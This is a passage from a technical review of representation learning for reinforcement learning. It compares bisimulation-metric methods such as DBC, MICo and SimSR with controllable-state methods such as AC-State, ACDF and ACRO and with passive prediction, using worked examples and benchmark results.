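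The exact metric can't grow this way. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no two states are more than 10 apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong therefore shorten any representation or prediction whose length exceeds half the maximum distance, here 5. They also point out that DBC measures current distances by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates, but future distances by straight-line distance. For a representation of 50 numbers, the first measure can be about seven times the second. The proofs that a unique metric exists don't cover this mix of distances.

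The second failure is collapse. For deterministic transitions, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that

$$\text{average on-policy distance}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\times\text{average difference in expected reward},$$

where both averages run over pairs of states that the policy visits. If the agent spends one step in a thousand in a state with reward 1 and the rest in states with reward 0, the average reward difference is about 0.002. With $\gamma=0.9$, the average distance is then 0.02, out of a possible 10. An encoder that fits these distances puts nearly all images in the same place, and the policy then has too little information to find more reward. Zhang and colleagues had proved that the metric converges if the policy keeps improving, but a collapsed encoder can prevent that improvement.

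Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proposed two remedies. The first rewards the agent for reaching situations that its dynamics model predicts badly. The second trains an inverse model to infer the action from the representations before and after it, which forces the encoder to keep information about the agent's effects even before there is any reward.

The researchers tested these changes on a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns reward only within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC's representations grew extremely large and it failed, while the version with bounded lengths succeeded, as did SAC. When the researchers added irrelevant random numbers to the input, SAC also failed, but the version with both bounded lengths and the curiosity reward still worked. In a second task, driving a car up a hill, no method without the curiosity reward made progress, and DBC with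 the curiosity reward but without the bound was unstable.

Adding an inverse model to prevent collapse also changes what the abstraction keeps. The delivery robot's lamp doesn't affect reward, so bisimulation drops it, but the abstraction must keep the lamp's state for an inverse model to infer whether the robot has just switched it. This remedy therefore combines bisimulation with the rival principle of keeping what the agent controls.

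### Distances from samples

Castro and three colleagues removed the need for a Gaussian model in *MICo* (2021). Their distance pairs next states at random instead of looking for the cheapest pairing:

$$u^\pi(s,t)=|R^\pi(s)-R^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\pi(s',t')\big],\qquad s'\sim P^\pi(s),\ t'\sim P^\pi(t)\ \text{independently}.$$

An agent can estimate the expectation from two recorded transitions. The drawback is that a state can be at a positive distance from itself. Suppose the robot is equally likely to end up at the kerb or in the middle of the road, which are 10 apart and each at distance 0 from itself. Two independent copies of the robot end up in different places half the time, so their average distance is 5. The Wasserstein distance between their distributions is 0, because the distributions are identical. With independent sampling, two images that differ only in their clouds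 would also be a positive distance apart.

MICo accommodates this by making the distance between two representations depend on their lengths as well as the angle between them. The MICo paper reports strong performance on Atari games for several agents combined with this method.

Zang, Li and Wang (2022), in *SimSR*, argued that collapse is more likely when the distance from a state to itself can be positive. They scale every representation to length 1 and define distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, so the distance from any state to itself is 0. The full version of SimSR also samples next representations from learned dynamics models. It outperformed every other method tested on three of five control tasks with plain backgrounds, and it outperformed the other bisimulation methods on the two tasks with video backgrounds. Without the scaling, its performance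 was unacceptable.

SimSR's distance can't exceed 2, but bisimulation distances can reach 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. Luo and colleagues show that unit-norm representations therefore can't always reproduce the target metric. If SimSR works well on a problem where bisimulation distances exceed 2, an exact match to the metric can't be the reason.

### A new reward gap and adaptive weights

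Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind DBC, addressed the on-policy metric's habit of averaging away differences between actions, which can put a red and a green light at distance 0. They replace the difference between average rewards with the average difference between rewards, which is never smaller:

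$$\big|\mathbb{E}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}[r_j]\big|\le\mathbb{E}\big[|r_i-r_j|\big].$$

This change isn't enough on its own. In the earlier example of the robot that should wait on red and go on green, the new distance between red and green under a random policy with $\gamma=0.9$ is $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. But the distance between red and itself is also 5, because two independently chosen actions earn different rewards half the time.

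The more important change is that Zhang and colleagues compare state-action pairs. "Wait on red" and "wait on green" earn different rewards, and their distance is $1+0.9\cdot5=5.5$. "Wait on red" and "go on green" earn the same reward, and their distance is $4.5$. An encoder can reproduce this difference only if it keeps the colour of the light.

They also let training adjust the balance between immediate reward and later states. The new target is $(1-c)\,|r_i-r_j|+c\,U$, where $U$ is the distance between the next states. Training adjusts $c$ to reduce the mismatch between targets and current distances, which doesn't directly favour a weight that helps the policy. A low weight on the future also has little theoretical support. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a future weight of 0.5, a bound by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong on the difference between two states' values becomes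 196 points looser. Values can't differ by more than 100, so the bound is then uninformative. Yet the same researchers found surprisingly strong results with low weights.

Zhang and colleagues added each metric to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly altered copies of its images, and tested it on nine control tasks. The original versions of MICo and SimSR each made the agent worse on seven tasks. Revised MICo improved it on eight, and revised SimSR improved it on all nine. On the hard version of a task in which an arm reaches for a target, DrQ-v2 scored 572 alone, 307 with original MICo and 963 with revised MICo.

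These gains are large, but they come from three training runs per task. The backgrounds were also plain, so the results don't show that the revised metrics remove distractors better. TACO, which trains representations of states and action sequences to be informative about later states, still scored higher than revised MICo on six tasks and higher than revised SimSR on seven.

### A benchmark of five methods

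Luo and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the metric itself causes such gains. They compared DBC, DBC with bounded lengths, MICo, SimSR and RAP, a 2022 method by Chen and Pan that corrects for randomness in sampled rewards. The baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, have no metric loss.

The study covers 370 combinations of task and noise. In 200 of them (20 tasks with 10 kinds of noise), the agent receives physical measurements, such as joint angles, along with random numbers. Another 84 (14 tasks with 6 backgrounds) use images, and 56 test image-based agents on backgrounds they didn't see in training. In the remaining 30, a random matrix mixes the measurements with the noise, so the agent can't filter out the noise by ignoring some of its inputs.

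SimSR did best on most tasks with measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, and DBC came last overall. RAP's result is weaker evidence for metrics than it appears, because Luo and colleagues ran RAP with a setting from its published code that, by their account, almost disables metric learning.

Most earlier studies also used an easy test, black-and-white video backgrounds, which were hardly harder for SAC and DeepMDP than plain ones. Fresh random noise in every background pixel was the hardest condition. Agents also performed poorly on unfamiliar still images, and their performance dropped more from familiar to unfamiliar videos in colour than in black and white.

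**The denoising factor.** Returns don't show directly whether an encoder has removed noise, so Luo and colleagues introduced a second measure. Pos is the average distance between the representations of two observations with the same task-relevant state but different noise. Neg is the average distance between the representations of two observations chosen at random from those the policy encounters. The denoising factor is

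$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{\mathrm{Neg}-\mathrm{Pos}}{\mathrm{Neg}+\mathrm{Pos}}.$$

If noise moves a representation by 1 on average and random pairs are 3 apart, the factor is $(3-1)/(3+1)=0.5$. An encoder that ignores noise completely scores 1 if it keeps any other information. It scores 1 even if it keeps the delivery robot's position but loses the traffic light. Because the factor can't detect a missing relevant feature, it is useful only alongside returns.

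Methods are also hard to compare because several losses usually train the same encoder and each agent collects different data. In their isolated setting, Luo and colleagues therefore used a SAC agent to collect the data for every metric they tested. They trained a separate encoder on the metric loss alone, and this encoder had no influence on the agent.

These encoders removed some noise, but less than an encoder trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement, and adding reward prediction brought little.

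The tests that isolated the losses used six tasks whose observations combined measurements with noise drawn independently at every step. This kind of noise suits self-prediction, because keeping unpredictable features doesn't improve its predictions. Predictable distractions, such as drifting clouds, would be a harder test. DeepMDP remained competitive on image tasks with video backgrounds, but Luo and colleagues didn't isolate the losses there.

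**Layer normalisation.** Much of the difference between methods came from normalisation. In the initial comparison on measurements, SimSR scaled its representations to length 1, while DeepMDP had no normalisation. Luo and colleagues then added layer normalisation to every method. It shifts and rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The following scores are out of 1,000, and the averages cover the six tasks they selected for closer study.

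| Method | Metric loss | Six-task average, without → with | Finger/turn_hard, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 → 546 | 178 → 496 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 → 790 | 168 → 926 |
| DBC | yes | 226 → 312 | 98 → 96 |
| DBC, bounded lengths | yes | 520 → 570 | 415 → 473 |
| MICo | yes | 411 → 516 | 207 → 335 |
| RAP | yes | 399 → 491 | 111 → 201 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 → 772 | 885 → 917 |

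On finger/turn_hard, in which a simulated finger must rotate an object to a target, layer normalisation raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926. DeepMDP doesn't learn a metric, but this matched the best metric method, SimSR, which had scored 885 without layer normalisation. Luo and colleagues also found that self-prediction was crucial to SimSR's success on tasks with noisy measurements.

In this benchmark, DeepMDP and DBC both predict rewards and their own next representations, and they differ mainly in that DBC adds a metric loss. With layer normalisation, DeepMDP averages 790 and DBC averages 312, so the metric loss appears to hurt performance. In an earlier comparison, Tomar and colleagues (2021) also found that a simple baseline with the two prediction losses outperformed DBC on tasks with distractors.

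### Approximation and exact theory

All five methods try to approximate either the on-policy metric or a relative of MICo, and their approximations are rough. None approximates the ordinary bisimulation metric, which compares states under every action.

One reason is that the replay buffer contains actions and rewards from earlier policies, while the on-policy metric describes the current one. Using individual samples also causes error. If the robot takes different actions in two identical situations, the recorded rewards may differ, and DBC's target is then positive for states that should be at distance 0. RAP corrects for this by estimating the variance of the rewards and subtracting it.

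Another reason is the learned dynamics model. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the resulting error in the value function. With $\gamma=0.99$ for both the metric and the return, their bound multiplies the model's error by

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99}\cdot\frac{2\cdot0.99}{1-0.99}=19{,}800.$$

A model error of 0.01, measured in bisimulation distance, gives a bound of 198, which is again uninformative if values lie between 0 and 100. The actual error may be much smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee that.

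Even a perfect estimate of the on-policy metric may not remove noise. Luo and colleagues prove that it removes noise if the policy ignores the noise, but an optimal policy may respond to noise when two actions are equally good. Suppose that with $\gamma=0.9$ the robot can collect 1 point now or 1.11 points a step later, and then the task ends. Both options are worth 1. If the robot takes the first under a cloud and the second under a clear sky, the on-policy distance between the two situations is $1+0.9\cdot1.11\approx2$. Training then pushes the encoder to keep information about the clouds, and as long as it does, the policy can keep responding to them. The same problem limits Li and colleagues' chain of abstractions, because merging bisimilar states preserves a policy's action values only if the policy treats those states alike.

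These results don't contradict the theorems about the exact metric, which assigns distance 0 to states that differ only in exogenous noise and bounds differences in optimal value. The benchmark tested estimates of related distances, not the exact metric. But agents that learn from images have to rely on estimates, so the benchmark results are a good reason to try self-prediction with normalisation in those agents before adding a metric loss.

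Newer methods need to be compared with that baseline, preferably under harder noise than black-and-white video. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests its method, VIBES, more broadly, on control tasks with visual distractions, the robot-manipulation benchmark Realistic ManiSkill and a simulated swimmer with 100 links. It uses significance tests to compare VIBES with every other method.

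### Using the metric to explore

Liang and colleagues use bisimulation to decide where an agent should explore, as well as to train its encoder. Their method, TEB, uses randomised reward predictions to keep distances from falling to zero.

TEB then gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, its distance from an average of the current training batch. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ earns the agent a bonus of

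$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent therefore gains by moving towards unusual states. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The policy can't change that total, so the bonus doesn't alter which policy is optimal. This argument assumes a fixed potential that depends only on the state. TEB's potential also depends on the action and changes during training, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method.

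On six robot-manipulation tasks with sparse rewards and distracting images, TEB outperformed the other methods. Its best success rates were 98.4% at pushing an object back and 87.9% at pulling one with a stick. Adding TEB's representation module to two other exploration methods also improved them. In one maze without rewards, TEB covered 87% of the area in 100,000 steps, while the next-best method covered 71%.

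In the maze, the agent received its coordinates directly and TEB didn't train an encoder, so the result supports the exploration bonus more than the abstraction. The manipulation results are more relevant to the abstraction, but TEB's encoder also learns from reward prediction and a dynamics model. Those two components made DeepMDP competitive without a metric, and the main ablations don't test them alone.

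## The view that an abstraction should keep what the agent can control

Controllable-state methods learn without rewards, using only a record of the agent's actions and the images before and after each one. They keep the endogenous state, which includes whatever the agent's actions influence and whatever changes the effect of those actions, such as an obstacle in a robot's way.

The main attraction is that the agent can learn its abstraction before it has a task, whereas bisimulation needs rewards. The controllable abstraction can also be reused when the task changes. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* that the endogenous state is enough for an optimal policy whenever the reward doesn't depend on the exogenous state. Unlike a robot trained with bisimulation, the delivery robot could therefore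 start signalling with its lamp without learning a new encoder.

The abstraction leaves out distractors, even vivid and predictable ones, because they don't help to infer what the agent did. Lamb and colleagues compare the world to a video game, in which a small engine tracks the effects of the player's input while pictures and sound take up nearly all the storage. When the 1993 game *Link's Awakening* was remade in 2019, its file grew from 8 megabytes to 5.8 gigabytes, although it played much the same. A model that infers actions needs only the engine and can ignore the graphics that it would have to learn to predict images.

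Keeping too much can also do harm. In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline algorithms repeatedly replace their estimate of an action's value with the reward plus the best estimated value at the next state. The usual convergence proofs require that the agent can express every updated estimate using only the encoder's output. Islam and colleagues prove that the endogenous state always meets this condition and that an abstraction that keeps more may not. Suppose an encoder keeps the robot's position and the clouds but not the wind. If the current estimate depends on the clouds, the updated one depends on where the clouds will be next, and therefore on the wind, which is missing from the encoder's output.

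### One-step inverse models

A one-step inverse model infers the action $a_t$ from $\phi(x_t)$ and $\phi(x_{t+1})$. Training adjusts the encoder and the model together, so the encoder keeps whatever helps to identify the action. Bayes' rule shows why exogenous features don't help. In an Ex-BMDP, if the policy that collected the data depends only on the endogenous state, then

$$P(a\mid x,x')=\frac{q(x'\mid s',\xi')\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b q(x'\mid s',\xi')\,p(s'\mid s,b)\,p(\xi'\mid\xi)\,\pi(b\mid s)}=\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b p(s'\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

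The factors for the image and the clouds are the same for every action, so they cancel, and a perfect inverse model makes the same prediction with or without the clouds.

An encoder can keep enough information to identify every action and still lose things the agent controls. Islam and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that grabs a block. The positions of the joints before and after one step reveal the command, so a one-step model can leave out the block. But a model that infers the first movement from one image before the grasp and another after it needs information about where the block was.

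Another shortcut is a display of the last action. If a car's brake light shows that the driver has just braked, a one-step model can infer the action from the light without encoding anything about the road. A model that infers the first of several actions can't use this shortcut, because by the time of the second image the display shows a later action. A display of all recent actions would give that model a shortcut too.

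### A ring of six states

Lamb and colleagues illustrate the weakness of one-step models with a ring of states numbered 1 to 6, in which the agent can move forward or back. Suppose the encoder merges opposite states, representing 1 and 4 as A, 2 and 5 as B, and 3 and 6 as C. Moving forward always leads from A to B, B to C and C to A, and moving back does the reverse. The letters before and after a step therefore determine the action, so the one-step loss is zero even though the encoder doesn't distinguish opposite states.

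This merger is correct, though, by the definition of an Ex-BMDP. Both actions take the agent from an odd-numbered state to an even-numbered one or the reverse, so the parity of the state number alternates at every step whatever the agent does, which makes it exogenous. Opposite states have the same letter and differ only in parity, and the next letter depends only on the current letter and the action. Training on images several steps apart wouldn't separate the opposite states either, as long as the model is given the number of steps between the images.

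If the agent has a third action, staying in place, it can control parity, because moving flips parity and staying doesn't. The merger then destroys controllable information. The one-step loss is still zero, because staying leaves the letter unchanged and the two moves change it in different directions. The error shows up over two steps. Getting from state 1 to state 2 in two steps takes one move forward and one stay, while getting to state 5 takes two moves back, but the merged encoder gives states 2 and 5 the same letter.

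Three steps expose it in a different pair of states. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, seven bring the agent back to where it started and two bring it to the opposite state. If the agent chooses actions uniformly at random, the probabilities for its first action are:

| End state | Sequences | Forward | Back | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the start | 7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| Opposite the start | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
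| Either, if the encoder merges them | 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Over these nine sequences, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.99 if the encoder separates the two end states and $\ln 3\approx1.10$ if it merges them. The right abstraction therefore gives a lower loss, even though the model can't identify the first action with certainty.

### From paths to AC-State

Efroni and colleagues built a multi-step method with guarantees, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). The agent begins each episode in the same endogenous state and follows a path, a sequence of actions fixed in advance. A classifier learns to infer the path from the final image. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability on every image, they lead to the same endogenous state, and PPE drops one of them. It then extends the remaining paths by one action and repeats. With $S$ endogenous states, $A$ actions and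 $H$ steps per episode, PPE needs on the order of

$$S^2A^2H\ln\frac{|\mathcal F|SAH}{\delta}$$

episodes, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of classifiers it chooses between and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The number of exogenous states doesn't appear.

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a combination lock, where only one of ten actions at each step lets the agent still reach the full reward. PPE solved locks of up to 40 steps, even with exogenous noise that persisted from one step to the next. An agent that used a one-step inverse model failed on a five-step lock. An agent that learned a bisimulation metric also failed at that length, because it had almost no rewards to learn from. However, PPE requires nearly deterministic endogenous dynamics and the same start in every episode, and it learns a separate encoder for each time step.

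AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, learns one encoder from a single unbroken run. It picks a time $t$ and a gap $k$ of at most $K$ steps, and trains a multi-step inverse model to infer the first action:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\mathbb E_{t,\;k\sim U(1,K)}\big[-\log P(a_t\mid\phi(x_t),\phi(x_{t+k}),k)\big].$$

An encoder that copies the whole image also minimises this loss. AC-State therefore searches for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that minimise it. In practice, it approximates this search by assigning each image to one of a limited number of codes and penalising the information the encoder retains.

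The argument that this recovers the endogenous state has two parts. First, the Bayes calculation extends to $k$ steps, so the encoder never needs exogenous features. Second, the encoder has to distinguish any two endogenous states that the agent can reach from a common start in the same number of steps. Let $k$ be the smallest such number. No first action can lead towards both states, because the agent could then reach both from the next state in $k-1$ steps. The first action therefore depends on which state the agent reached.

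The proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many endogenous states, and they change deterministically
- the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within $D$ steps
- a single image reveals the state
- the policy that collects the data tries every action in every endogenous state and ignores exogenous features
- the data is unlimited.

These conditions exclude continuous motion and robots that can break or get permanently stuck. They also make scenes with many movable objects impractical, since ten objects that can each be in 20 places have about 10 trillion arrangements.

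Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions for six hours, producing 14,000 samples. The background contained a television, flashing lights and moving people. AC-State's representation identified the arm's position 99.83% of the time, compared with 86.75% for a one-step inverse model, 33% for a contrastive method and about 21% for both an autoencoder and a model that predicted the next image. The one-step inverse model merged the three positions in the middle row. Unlike the merger in the two-action ring, this was a real error, because the arm sometimes stayed where it was, so no clock-like feature separated those positions.

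In a second test, the agent saw nine mazes, each with its own moving agent, and controlled the agent in only one. Some actions sent it back to the start. If a third of actions do this, the chance of taking 20 random steps without a reset is $(2/3)^{20}$, about 0.03%. AC-State explored by planning routes to rarely visited states with its own abstraction. The first action of each trip was random, and the inverse model learned to infer that action. Within 25,000 steps the agent had visited all 68 states of its maze, while agents that used contrastive learning, an autoencoder or image prediction visited 20 to 25.

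These results are strong, but both environments are small and discrete, as the theory requires. AC-State only approximated the smallest encoder, using 77 codes for the 68 maze states after 20,000 steps. The maze comparison didn't include a one-step inverse model, so the arm experiment is better evidence that looking several steps ahead helps.

### Distant states and periodic motion

The proof for AC-State has a gap because it assumes that the agent can reach any two endogenous states from a common starting state in the same number of steps, and that $D$ steps are enough. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that both assumptions can fail. They call the smallest number of steps that works for a given pair of states the witness distance.

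One of their examples amounts to a robot that makes round trips from a depot. The short loop passes one stop and takes two steps, while the long loop passes two stops and takes three. The robot chooses only at the depot. Getting from one place to another takes at most three steps, so $D=3$, but with gaps of up to three steps, AC-State can merge the second stop on the long loop with the stop on the short loop. The encoder is forced to separate them only with a four-step gap, because four steps after leaving the depot, the robot can be at the long loop's second stop only if it took the short loop first, and at the short loop's stop only if it took the long loop first.

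Levine and colleagues prove that any finite witness distance is at most $2D^2+D$, which is 21 steps for $D=3$. They also construct problems in which AC-State fails for any $K$ below roughly $D^2/2$, so in the worst case $K$ must grow with the square of $D$.

Periodic motion causes a failure that no choice of gap can fix. Suppose two loops, left and right, start and end at the depot, and each takes three steps and passes two stops. One or two steps after the robot leaves the depot, its location shows which loop it took. After three steps it is back at the depot, and its location no longer shows its first choice. AC-State's objective therefore doesn't require the encoder to distinguish the first stop on the left loop from the second. But if the encoder merges them, the agent can't predict the next state, because the merged state sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the depot.

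The repair, called ACDF, adds a forward model that predicts the encoder's next output from its current output and the action. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACDF}}(\phi)=\mathcal L(\phi)+\min_g\,\mathbb E\big[-\log g(\phi(x_{t+1})\mid\phi(x_t),a_t)\big],$$

with $K$ at least as large as the largest finite witness distance. The second term penalises the merger in the two-loop example because the next state is uncertain. It doesn't penalise the merger in the ring without a stay action, where the next letter is always predictable. This is as it should be. Levine and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, any encoder that minimises the combined loss gives a valid endogenous state.

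In a maze with periodic dynamics and image observations, ACDF learned an encoder good enough for planning in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. In the original nine-maze environment, both succeeded every time. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the failures are edge cases, since a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough for AC-State to work with $K=D$. ACDF's forward model is still worth adding, because in their simulations it reduced the data needed even where AC-State would have succeeded.

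They also show that the smallest endogenous state needn't be unique, which weakens the claim that one abstraction serves many tasks. Suppose the robot can toggle its lamp or leave it alone, and a street light alternates between on and off at every step. One valid encoder records whether the lamp is on. Another records whether the lamp matches the street light, which is equally predictable from the robot's actions. An agent with the second encoder can't tell whether the lamp is on, so it can't carry out a task that requires the lamp to be on.

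### Continuous states

Islam and colleagues adapted the multi-step loss to continuous robot control. Their method, ACRO, replaces the limited set of codes with a list of real numbers. It trains the encoder on recordings without rewards, then freezes it while an offline algorithm learns the task. On 12 sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, without added distractors, agents with ACRO's encoder averaged 415.8 points, compared with 363.9 for the next-best method and 288.4 for a one-step inverse model. ACRO also scored highest when the researchers added videos that changed every episode, and when they showed nine robots, only one of which the agent controlled.

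The gain over one-step models depended on who had collected the data. The following scores come from a separate test in which the researchers varied the model's input:

| Input to the model | Random actions | Replay of a partly trained agent | Expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image and one up to 15 steps later (ACRO) | 82.9 | 228.8 | 525.8 |
| Current and next image | 94.7 | 241.0 | 187.5 |
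| Current image only | 0.5 | 229.4 | 496.8 |
| ACRO's images and the gap $k$ | 43.1 | 251.8 | 302.2 |

On expert data, a model that saw only the current image did almost as well as ACRO. Such a model learns to imitate the expert, so its encoder keeps whatever the expert responded to, whether or not the expert controlled it. Imitation may also explain ACRO's large advantage over the one-step model on expert data. On random data, where there is no expert to imitate, a longer horizon did not help. ACRO's scores are therefore weaker evidence for controllability as a principle than they first appear.

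Unlike AC-State, ACRO also doesn't give its model $k$, and the guarantee against distractors depends on the model having it. If the clouds have drifted a long way between two images, many steps have probably passed, and the first action is harder to infer. Training can therefore lead the encoder to keep the clouds, because they help the model set the confidence of its prediction. Even so, giving the model $k$ lowered the scores on both random and expert data, so this theoretical defect wasn't the main influence on performance.

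Guarantees for continuous states remain limited. Levine and colleagues mention earlier work by Mhammedi and others that proves such guarantees for linear dynamics. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses a one-step inverse model to train a predictor of continuous states, and notes that none of the finite-state theorems applies to this setting.

### A wall some distance away

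A wall next to the robot changes what "forward" does, so representing it helps a one-step inverse model infer the action. A wall five metres away has no effect on the next step, but a robot needs to represent it to plan a route. A multi-step inverse model could in principle learn to represent the distant wall, but when actions are random, the first of 15 steps has little influence on where the robot ends up, so the training signal is weak.

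Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, address this by borrowing the recursion from bisimulation. They first train a one-step encoder $\psi$ with an inverse model. They then define a distance in which differences in $\psi$ take the place of differences in reward:

$$d(s,t)=(1-c)\,\|\psi(s)-\psi(t)\|_1+c\,\mathbb E_{a\sim U(\mathcal A)}\big[W(d)\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\big].$$

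The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, acts as a discount factor, and $U(\mathcal A)$ is the uniform distribution over actions. Two states are close if the same actions have similar effects in both, now and later. A second encoder learns to reproduce this distance, much as DBC's encoder does for the on-policy metric. This distance compares the two states separately for each action before averaging, so differences between actions can't cancel out as they can in the on-policy metric.

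Suppose two rooms are identical except for a wall that the robot would meet after four moves north. The first term is zero because the wall isn't adjacent. The second term compares what happens after each action, so after four applications it includes the case where the robot has gone north each time and $\psi$ differs. With four equally likely directions, only one sequence in 256 reaches the wall in four moves, so the wall affects the distance only slightly. A larger $c$ gives distant differences more weight, although Rudolph and colleagues found that very large values can make training unstable.

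They prove that the distance has a unique solution and that the encoder ignores uncontrollable features, if the data comes from uniformly random actions and $\psi$ keeps only what the inverse model needs. They don't prove that the encoder keeps every controllable feature. For example, if $\psi$ relies on a display of the last action, the recursion starts from that mistake.

Rudolph and colleagues tested what the encoder had learned by adding single obstacles to a grid and measuring how much the representation changed. The one-step encoder responded only to obstacles next to the agent, while the new encoder also responded to more distant ones. When the agent was confined to a corridor, the new encoder ignored obstacles outside it, which the agent could see but never reach. This closely matches the principle, under which an obstacle matters only if it can block the agent.

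Agents with this encoder learned faster than the alternatives in grid navigation, a maze and a photorealistic house simulator, with the largest advantage in a maze with video backgrounds. The benefit was mainly faster learning, since a one-step encoder had caught up by the end of training, with final scores of −14.3 and −12.6 in the grid, −30.8 and −29.7 in the maze, and 0.775 and 0.772 in the house.

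ACRO did much worse in the grid and the maze, and in the maze with video backgrounds its encoder grouped images with similar backgrounds. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the similarity between successive video frames is the cause, which fits with ACRO's model not taking elapsed time as an input. The grid also falls outside AC-State's theory because its obstacles are random. The layout is part of the endogenous state because it changes what the actions do, but no sequence of actions leads from one layout to another.

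The agents in these experiments could adjust the encoder while learning from rewards. Rudolph and colleagues note that this matters for features such as a goal's position, which the agent can't control but needs to know.

### States that one image doesn't reveal

If a parked van hides the robot, the encoder can't determine the endogenous state from a single image and needs a memory of earlier ones. *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs* (2024) compares several ways of adding this memory. In one test, three curtains cover parts of a navigation environment that also contains exogenous noise. An encoder that receives only the current image gets the state wrong 52.7% of the time. The two best versions, which use past images and actions, reduce the error to just over 7%.

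Including past actions in the encoder's input can increase its error. In the version that gives the encoder its whole history, the error is 13.2% with images alone and 18.9% with both images and actions. The history up to the later image includes the action that the model is supposed to infer, so the encoder can copy that action instead of learning the state, a shortcut like the one in the brake-light example.

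### Policies that respond to exogenous features

All of these guarantees assume that the data-collection policy ignored exogenous features. Random actions and PPE's fixed paths satisfy this assumption, but most recordings of people and trained robots don't. When the policy depends on the exogenous state, $\pi(a\mid s)$ in the Bayes calculation becomes $\pi(a\mid s,\xi)$, and the exogenous state no longer cancels.

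Suppose the robot moves forward with probability 0.9 on green and 0.1 on red, and waits otherwise. The light is red or green at random at each step. Over a single step, the robot's movement reveals its action, so the light adds no information. If the robot has advanced by one position after two steps, it either moved and then waited, or waited and then moved. Without the light, each order is equally likely. If the light was red in the first image, the robot waited first with probability 0.9. A two-step inverse model can therefore predict the first action more accurately if it keeps the light.

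The extra feature happens to be useful here. But if a human operator drove more slowly under dark clouds, the encoder could keep information about the clouds for the same reason. AC-State's planned exploration carries a similar risk, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge, because mistakes in the encoder can make the agent's later actions depend on exogenous features.

One-step inverse models are less sensitive to how the data collector behaves. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) considers demonstrators who pursue different goals that the learner can't observe. A model that predicts actions from the current image alone can confuse the effects of the image with those of the hidden goal. An inverse model also receives the next image, so if each action has a distinct effect, it can identify the action whatever the goal was. The paper reports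 that inverse models are often preferable to the alternatives even without exogenous noise. Longer gaps between images help an encoder capture more of the endogenous state but make it more sensitive to the data collector's habits.

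## The view that passive prediction is enough

Inverse models need recorded actions and bisimulation needs rewards, but most video comes with neither. Supporters of passive prediction argue that an encoder that predicts video well already keeps the information needed for control, so the agent can later learn what its actions do from a small amount of extra data.

### A perfect predictor keeps enough

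The mathematical case starts from a set of conditions that Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, arranged by which ones imply which. For an encoder $\phi$ that reads one image at a time, observation prediction means that the representation and the action together determine the probabilities of the next image:

$$P(x'\mid x,a)=P_o(x'\mid\phi(x),a)\quad\text{for all }x,a.$$

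Self-prediction is a weaker condition, requiring only that the representation and the action determine the probabilities of the next representation, $z'=\phi(x')$. Reward prediction requires that they determine the expected reward. An encoder that satisfies both conditions merges only bisimilar states.

Suppose that the next image shows the reward, so that $r=\rho(x')$ for some function $\rho$. For the delivery robot, the next image would show that it has reached the customer or driven across on red. Observation prediction then implies the other two conditions, because

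$$\mathbb E[r\mid x,a]=\sum_{x'}\rho(x')\,P_o(x'\mid\phi(x),a),\qquad P(z'\mid x,a)=\sum_{x':\,\phi(x')=z'}P_o(x'\mid\phi(x),a).$$

Both right-hand sides depend on $x$ only through $\phi(x)$. Two images with the same representation therefore have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group, whatever the action. The encoder's grouping is thus a bisimulation relation, and the coarsest bisimulation merges everything this encoder merges. An agent can find an optimal policy by planning with the encoder's output. The encoder also doesn't depend on $\rho$, so it works for every task whose reward depends only on the next image, including a later task of signalling with the lamp.

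The proof needs small changes in other settings. If reward depends on the current image, the encoder must also keep enough information to reconstruct that image, because an encoder trained only to predict later images can drop a detail that is about to disappear. If the encoder has a memory, Ni and colleagues require that it can compute its new representation from the old one, the action and the new observation. Recurrent networks meet this requirement by design, but transformers, which compute each representation from the whole history, may not.

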